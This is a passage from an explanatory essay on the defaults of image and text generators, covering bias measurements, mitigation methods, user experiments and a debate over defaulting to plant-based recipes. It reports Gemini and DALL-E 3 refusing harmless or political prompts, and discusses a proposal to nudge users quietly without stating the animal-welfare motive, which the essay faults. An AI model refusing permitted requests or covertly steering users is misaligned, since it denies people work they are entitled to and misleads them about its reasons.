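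Removing the system prompt, a more direct test, made little difference. The average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA1.5, although SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. Park and colleagues also found that system prompts strengthened the gender associations in the vectors. When they converted the vectors back into words, the people described matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time. If most of those matches were for gender, chance would produce a match about half the time. System prompts therefore seem to contribute to the bias, but most of it remains without them.

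The reference distribution also makes the scores look worse than they should. It is an even split by age, which would require many accountants and surgeons to be very young or very old. Park and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another test with three groups of adults, in which Qwen-Image scored 0.728 and SANA1.5 scored 0.685.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Preference training can also strengthen a default if raters like text that feels typical. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that raters do, and call this tendency typicality bias.

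The 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The measure of an answer's typicality was its average log probability per token under two pre-trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A statistical model estimated how much typicality affected which answer got the higher helpfulness rating.

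The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer that is more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs would have about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. This effect is moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller pre-trained models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker support, because the researchers didn't match the answers in each pair for quality, and a model may simply give well-written answers a higher probability. In one dataset, GPT-4 judged the answers instead of a person.

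Even the matched pairs leave some doubt about the cause, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and raters may have rewarded those qualities. It is also unclear how far the result applies to burgers. Probability per token depends heavily on wording, so a lentil recipe in plain prose could count as more typical than a beef recipe in florid prose. Nobody has shown that raters prefer the beef recipe when both are equally well written.

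For the same reason, the estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula for preference training. The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but the estimates come from per-token averages. They are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a finished model.

The data used in post-training also affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured 13 versions of the open model OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. Two lines of the model were trained with the same sequence of methods but different data, and their outputs differed in variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can make outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Post-training therefore often reduces variety, but not always.

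Sometimes researchers can trace a default to particular post-training documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno on a stock pattern in machine-written fiction involving the name Elias and a lighthouse. They traced it to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This is compatible with the finding by Yahia and colleagues that stereotype scores barely change during post-training, because the stereotype benchmarks don't test for this pattern.

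### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list without probabilities. The diversity scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how different the answers are in meaning. For questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", the last row gives the share of those answers that appeared.

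| Task | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Correct answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Asking for a plain list produces most of the improvement, with 59% of the full gain for stories and 95% for correct answers. People who compared pairs of outputs agreed that adding probabilities helped, but only slightly for jokes. On a four-point scale of variety, they rated single jokes 1.83 on average, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01.

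*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a later study, found even less benefit from Verbalized Sampling when comparing it with a prompt that requests all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions with the simpler prompt and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

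Verbalized Sampling aims to undo the narrowing that preference training causes, so a default that was already in the corpus would survive even if the method worked perfectly. A model that always gives its most likely answer will write a beef recipe every time. If it lists four kinds of burger and the user picks one at random, each kind has a 25% chance. If the model also gives a probability for each kind, those probabilities should, in theory, recover the shares from pre-training, so beef would return to about 90%.

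The method also takes longer, and smaller models sometimes write worse answers when they have to produce several at once. The user has to know to ask for several answers, and someone who types "a burger recipe" and gets beef may not realise that the model could have offered other kinds.

### How OpenAI and Google corrected defaults

Companies have tried to make such corrections for everyone, in some cases for biases they had helped to create. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training images "created or amplified" biases towards certain demographics. For the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this reduced a bias against generating women, because the broad filters had caught a disproportionate number of images of women. Filtering may therefore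 make a model's training data differ from the web in ways that affect the model's defaults.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the images to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately. It applied the technique after training, "at the system level", but didn't explain how it worked. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates the announcement to 18 July 2022.

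In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The statement doesn't give the underlying percentages. If the figure compares two percentages, the earlier one can't have been above 8.3%, since twelve times that is 100%. A rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both fit, so the figure doesn't show whether few or most users reported diversity afterwards.

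The choice of reference distribution also matters here, because the world's population differs in makeup from the firefighters of any one country, most of whom may be men of a few ethnic groups. OpenAI was choosing a new default as well as correcting an old one. It changed the default only for people, which fits the finding by Bianchi and colleagues that DALL-E's household objects still looked North American.

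Google's attempt went badly wrong in public. In February 2024 it used the image model Imagen 2 to let Gemini, its conversational app, generate pictures of people. Users soon complained about historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). They also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature and that Elon Musk was among the critics.

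The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He said that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators and to work for users all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

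Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts. He didn't specify in the statement whether the tuning involved further training, hidden instructions or both.

The historical errors show how hard it is to decide when a prompt is underspecified. Neither "a Viking" nor "a firefighter" mentions race, so a rule based only on missing words will treat them alike, although history largely determines what the Viking should look like. Similarly, varying the patty would suit a request for "a burger" but not one for "a burger from a 1950s American diner", where beef is almost certainly right even though the prompt doesn't say so.

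Excessive caution can also vary by subject. When Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, it refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 66% of those about Taiwan, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts, and GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most about a fifth of those on any subject.

### Variety and accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested for the kind of mistake that Gemini made. It took prompts about people in historical events, added instructions asking for diversity, and compared the resulting pictures with the historical facts. In the gender tests, the instructions made the pictures more diverse in 38.6% of cases. In about two-thirds of those cases (26.3% of the total), the pictures also became less accurate. Accuracy was worse for race than for gender.

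The test uses events where the facts fix who was present, so these figures don't mean that variety usually reduces accuracy. If everyone at a treaty signing was a man, any picture with a woman in it is more diverse and less accurate, but no such fact determines the gender of "a doctor". In the other 61.4% of cases, the instruction didn't increase diversity.

Park and colleagues found that a general instruction to be fair can even increase bias. They replaced the usual system prompt with a fixed one containing such an instruction, and compared it with their own method, FairPro. In FairPro, the language model first identifies which stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger, then writes a system prompt for that request. This system prompt is meant to keep what the user specified and vary the rest. The table shows the bias scores for simple occupation prompts.

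| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction increased bias in both models. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the usual system prompt didn't help much, with scores of 0.850 and 0.862. FairPro worked better, and it added only 5% to Qwen-Image's generation time and 23% to SANA1.5's. But it left both models far from an even split, and its effect on age was small.

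FairPro hardly changed the scores on a general test of how well the pictures followed their prompts. On the occupation prompts, SANA1.5's text-matching score fell from 0.275 to 0.262, while Qwen-Image's stayed the same. Neither measure covers historical accuracy. A method that handles each prompt separately should do better with "a Viking" than a fixed rule does, if the language model is accurate enough about history, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

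### What more recent systems do

The revised prompts that Urman and colleagues collected partly show what companies have done since the Gemini episode. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 rewrote the prompt "a family" to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. It also adjusted the ethnic groups it named to the country. The ten most distinctive words in its revised prompts for China included "Han", "Uighur", "Hui", "Zhuang", "Manchu" and "Tibetan", and those for Cameroon included "Fulani" and "Bantu".

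None of these names appears in the corresponding lists from spring 2026 for Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The newer systems may rely less on naming ethnic groups in the revised prompt, but they haven't necessarily stopped, since "ethnicity" is among GPT-Image's most distinctive words for the United States and "Hispanic" is among Imagen's. Companies could also have moved the correction into the image model's training, where revised prompts wouldn't show it.

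The Chinese example also makes the flattening score harder to interpret. If a system mentions Uighur and Hui people in many prompts about China and nowhere else, those words count toward the score just as "dragon" and "bamboo" do. Part of a high score could therefore come from an attempt to show more of a country's people.

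## Which defaults do harm, and which should be changed

Audits can show that a model's defaults are skewed, but not whether those defaults change what people write, believe or eat. Researchers have run experiments on writers and viewers to find out. Most of these experiments measured effects within a single session, and none of those below involved recipes.

### Effects on writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Fifty-three people wrote unaided. The other 65 saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed and could accept each by pressing a key.

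The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi as their favourite, while three of the 36 who saw suggestions did. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, chance would have put all three in the larger group about 21% of the time. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about it barely differed, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

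The evidence on style is better. Indian and American essays on the same topic were more alike when both groups had suggestions (average cosine similarity 0.54) than when neither did (0.48). Suggestions moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. One Indian who wrote unaided described Malabar-style chicken biryani, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who accepted suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote the essays.

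*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 new participants. Indians again relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 44% of their text, compared with 18% of the Americans'. Unlike in the earlier study, Indians did not edit suggestions significantly more often than Americans, though the two studies measured editing differently. All participants received suggestions, so the study can't confirm that suggestions make Indian writing more American.

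Defaults other than American ones also influence writers. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American workers wrote difficult emails to a boss in their own languages. Each person wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Unaided, the Japanese workers used more apologies, hedges and similar markers per 100 words than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7, and the indirect draft raised the American count by 4.9. Drafts that suited the writer's culture changed the count by about 0.5 or less.

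Between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the drafts, which partly explains this result, since a draft unlike the writer's usual style was bound to produce the larger change. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts with the strongest possible contrast and analysed only people who had asked for a draft both times, which 97% of the Japanese and 64% of the Americans did. The experiment still shows that most people who ask for a draft keep nearly all of it, even when it doesn't sound like them.

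Suggestions can also affect what writers think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that argued for one side influenced both their posts and their answers to a later survey. But that assistant was deliberately opinionated, and a default suggestion of pizza is a much weaker influence.

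### Effects on viewers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect of skewed pictures. When they asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the first group and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group. The difference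 between these changes is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13.

The true effect could therefore be small. Participants also knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a follow-up but did not test how long the effect lasts. In another of their experiments, people judging moving dots underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm improved their judgement.

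*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with text in four experiments on 782 people. Participants chose character traits to describe strangers from their photographs, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias. Advice against the stereotypes had less influence, but it became more persuasive when GPT-3.5 explained it.

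These results suggest that changing a default can reduce stereotyping as well as increase it, at least for a few minutes. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender stereotypes in predictive text, notes earlier findings that examples that contradict a stereotype can briefly reduce implicit bias, but that this bias is hard to change meaningfully.

### The argument for choosing defaults deliberately

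People who want developers to choose defaults on ethical grounds usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The prompt leaves a detail open.
2. The system has to fill it in.
3. No way of filling it in is neutral.
4. Over many prompts, the choice affects people or animals.
5. Developers should therefore choose defaults with those effects in mind.

"A burger" may leave less open than the argument assumes, because a person who types "burger" with no qualifier may feel that they have asked for beef. "A quick dinner" is a better example for the argument because it suggests no particular ingredient. Context can also settle a detail that the words omit, as Google found when Gemini drew Black Vikings.

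A system doesn't always have to fill in what a request leaves out, either. A chatbot can ask a question or offer three recipes, and a story can omit details of appearance that a picture has to show. The second premise is therefore true of most pictures and single recipes, but not of conversations.

No default is neutral in its effects, since beef, chicken and lentils all have different consequences. But a developer can avoid favouring any side in a moral dispute by applying one rule to every subject, such as "give people what they most probably want". Many critics of ethical defaults want this kind of neutrality. It would still require deliberate choices, because reporting bias, sampling software and raters' preferences can all make a model's unadjusted output differ from what people want.

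How much a default affects people depends on which detail it fills in. Sesame seeds on a hamburger bun are no cause for concern. The experiments on writing and on financial managers support the claim that defaults influence style and stereotypes, though mostly over a short period. For food, the claim that defaults influence people depends on evidence from outside AI.

If "in mind" means that developers should consider foreseeable effects, the conclusion is modest and hard to object to when changing a default takes little effort. It does not follow that developers should always choose the default with the best consequences for the world. The foreseeable effects include unwanted answers, loss of trust, and a few companies gaining influence over how hundreds of millions of people eat.

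### The proposal for plant-based recipes

*Plant-Based Defaults*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to food, proposing that ChatGPT suggest a plant-based dish whenever a user asks for a recipe without mentioning meat. In its example, a user asks for a quick dinner, and ChatGPT suggests a chickpea and vegetable stir-fry, introduces it as "healthy, affordable, and good for the planet", and offers to adapt it for chicken or beef.

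The main reason to change the meat default is the scale of animal farming. The post estimates that people kill over 80 billion land animals and up to 3 trillion aquatic animals for food each year, most of them after severe suffering. It also argues that defaults strongly affect choices, citing a review in which people chose 53% to 87% fewer meat dishes when the plant-based meal was the default. Users who want meat can still ask for it.

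The evidence that ChatGPT defaults to meat or seafood comes from a handful of prompts. The post's author asked for a quick dinner idea and got garlic butter shrimp, and a reader who tried the same prompt three times got the same dish each time. The reader added that ChatGPT always ended by offering something like a vegetarian version. The proposal would therefore have ChatGPT suggest the vegetarian version first and offer the meat or seafood version afterwards.

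The post also estimates how many animals this would spare. It assumes that 1% of the 500 million users ChatGPT had at the time ask for a recipe each day, that half of those requests are open enough for a plant-based answer, and that the new default changes 30% of the resulting meals:

500,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 750,000 meals a day.

That is about 274 million meals a year, which would spare about 9 million animals at one animal for every 30 meals. The post calls these assumptions minimal, but the 30% is a guess. In a canteen, the default meal arrives unless the diner asks for something else, but a recipe has no effect until somebody buys the ingredients and cooks it, and asking for a different one takes seconds. If the default changed 3% of meals instead of 30%, it would spare about 900,000 animals.

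The number of animals per meal also varies widely around the average of one per 30 meals. One cow provides hundreds of burgers, while a plate of shrimp can contain a dozen animals. Replacing shrimp dinners would therefore spare far more animals than replacing the same number of beef burgers, although beef does more damage to the climate than most other foods.

#### What users expect

One objection is that people want a system to give them the usual thing. The closest evidence concerns pictures of people. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the shares of men and women in a group, such as nurses or chief executives. They then showed each participant AI-generated pictures of ten members of one group, covering every mix from no women to ten, and asked which mix was appropriate.

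On average, people preferred a gender mix close to the one they believed was real. Their preferences matched their beliefs exactly in 26% of cases, and many others differed by only one person in ten. Only 5% chose an even split when they believed the real one was uneven. Another 14% wanted all ten people to be of the more common gender, though they didn't believe this was accurate. For chief executives, the average preference was about 14 percentage points closer to an even split than the average belief.

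By analogy, most people who ask for a burger probably want the kind they think of as normal. But Richter and colleagues point out that preferences don't settle what is ethical. Preferences may also depend partly on the defaults. Glickman and Sharot found that skewed pictures change people's judgements about who works as a financial manager. If people also want pictures to match what they believe, a skewed default could come to seem correct.

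#### Autonomy

Critics can also say that the proposal takes advantage of inattention, because it changes what people eat only if many of them accept a dish they would not have chosen themselves. Supporters reply that a meat default takes advantage of the same inattention, and that offering chicken or beef leaves every option open.

The reply works only if the system is honest about its reasons. The post says its example explains why the user is getting a plant-based dish, but the example mentions health, cost and the planet and leaves out animals, the post's main concern. Elsewhere the post recommends nudging people "quietly, unobtrusively". A more candid example would say that the assistant suggests plant-based meals first partly because of animal welfare.

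Telling users why a model defaults to plant-based recipes might weaken the default's effect. When Gao and colleagues showed people a chart of the AI's supposed values before they wrote anything, the share of text that came from suggestions fell from 36% to 24%. Two other versions of the chart, which people saw after answering questions about their own values, had no significant effect. If users respond to an explanation of the recipe default as they did to the first chart, an explained default would spare fewer animals than an unexplained one, and supporters who value autonomy would have to accept that.

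#### Cultural imposition

A single worldwide food default chosen by an American company looks like the kind of influence that Agarwal and colleagues criticise. Supporters of a plant-based default can answer that the present default is also imposed, and that theirs would suit India's many vegetarians better than shrimp or beef does. This is a good answer for India but less convincing for people whose traditional diet depends on fish or herding. A chickpea stir-fry with brown rice also comes from a particular culture. Choosing plant-based dishes from the user's own cuisine would meet part of the objection.

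#### Disagreement about animals

The hardest objection is that people disagree about how much animals matter. The post compares meat recipes with hate speech and disinformation, which ChatGPT already avoids. But most people eat meat, and eating it is legal almost everywhere, so a company that discouraged it would be taking a side in that disagreement.

Supporters reply that disagreement is no reason to prefer the meat default, which also favours one side. They can add that even a modest chance that farm animals' suffering matters greatly should count for something when billions of animals are involved. The post goes further and claims that factory farming probably causes more suffering than all human violence combined, citing over 8 billion animal-years of suffering each year against about 2 billion human-years caused by violence in the whole twentieth century. This comparison counts an animal-year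 and a human-year equally. If an animal-year counted for less than about a quarter of a human-year, one year of farming would no longer exceed the human total, though several years still might.

This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to mention a plant-based option every time, since doing so barely inconveniences the user, but a weaker reason to put that option first without saying why. Campaigners against alcohol, sugar or air travel could make similar arguments, and a company that accepted them all would soon have an assistant that few people wanted to use.

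### Five policies for "a burger"

The table compares five policies for a burger recipe. The Chicago and Mumbai entries are illustrations based on the menus described earlier, not survey results. "Vary" means choosing at random among beef, chicken, plant-based and other patties, with equal probability.

| Policy | User in Chicago | User in Mumbai | Known vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the corpus | Beef, probably as expected | Beef, which the local McDonald's doesn't sell | Beef, which is useless |
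| Follow local custom | Beef | Chicken or a potato patty | Beef in Chicago, perhaps potato in Mumbai |
| Vary | Beef a quarter of the time | Beef a quarter of the time | Meat at least half the time |
| Ask | A question with a fairly predictable answer | A useful question | An annoying question |
| Least harmful | Plant-based, perhaps unwanted | Plant-based, often suitable | Plant-based, as wanted |

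The vegetarian's column shows that a system should use the information it has about a person before it applies any default. If that information includes the fact that the user doesn't eat meat, the system doesn't need a default to decide whether to include meat.

For most people in Mumbai, a default based on local custom is better than one based on the training corpus, but location is weak evidence about an individual. The user might be a visitor from Chicago, or a Jain who avoids root vegetables and so can't eat a potato patty. Sakai and colleagues warn that adapting automatically to a user's culture risks stereotyping and wrong guesses, while leaving the settings to users gives them more work.

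Suppose that getting a wrong recipe and correcting it is four times as much trouble for the user as answering a question about which kind of burger they want. Asking then saves trouble on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in four. The system should answer without asking in Chicago if beef suits 90% of users there, but it should ask in Mumbai if its best guess suits only half. This rule counts only the user's trouble, so it leaves out effects on animals and the climate.

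Which default is least harmful depends on the harm being measured. A beef burger requires fewer animal deaths than a chicken burger, because a cow provides many more meals, but it produces more emissions. A plant-based patty does well on both measures, but only if the user cooks it instead of rejecting the recipe and going out for a cheeseburger.

A mixture of policies would work better than any one of them. The system could give the most likely local recipe and add a line explaining how to make it with lentils, or offer two or three short options when the most likely choice is unclear. That would serve the user in Mumbai and make the plant-based version easy to choose in Chicago, without assuming that everyone wants it. Supporters of the proposal would object that the dish listed first still has the advantage. They may be right, and a trial that recorded what people cooked would measure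 that advantage.

### Why doctors are different

The case for changing a default about people is stronger than the case for changing the hamburger default in at least two ways. A woman in a white coat fully satisfies a request for a picture of a doctor, while a lentil burger may not satisfy someone who wanted beef. Many more people also agree that women belong in medicine than that people should stop eating cows.

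The beef burger and male doctor defaults also do harm in different ways. A picture of a beef burger harms cattle only if it leads someone to eat beef, and a plant-based burger might look the same. A series of pictures showing only male doctors is a representational harm whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. No single picture in the series is wrong, so varying the gender from one picture to the next can solve the problem. Varying burger recipes at random, however, would give many people recipes for food they can't or won't eat.

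Asking users what they want works better for burger recipes than for pictures of doctors. People generally know whether they eat beef, and they are the ones who will eat the meal. Someone who needs a picture of a doctor may have no preference about gender, and if most people answered "a man" out of habit, the pictures as a whole would be as skewed as before.
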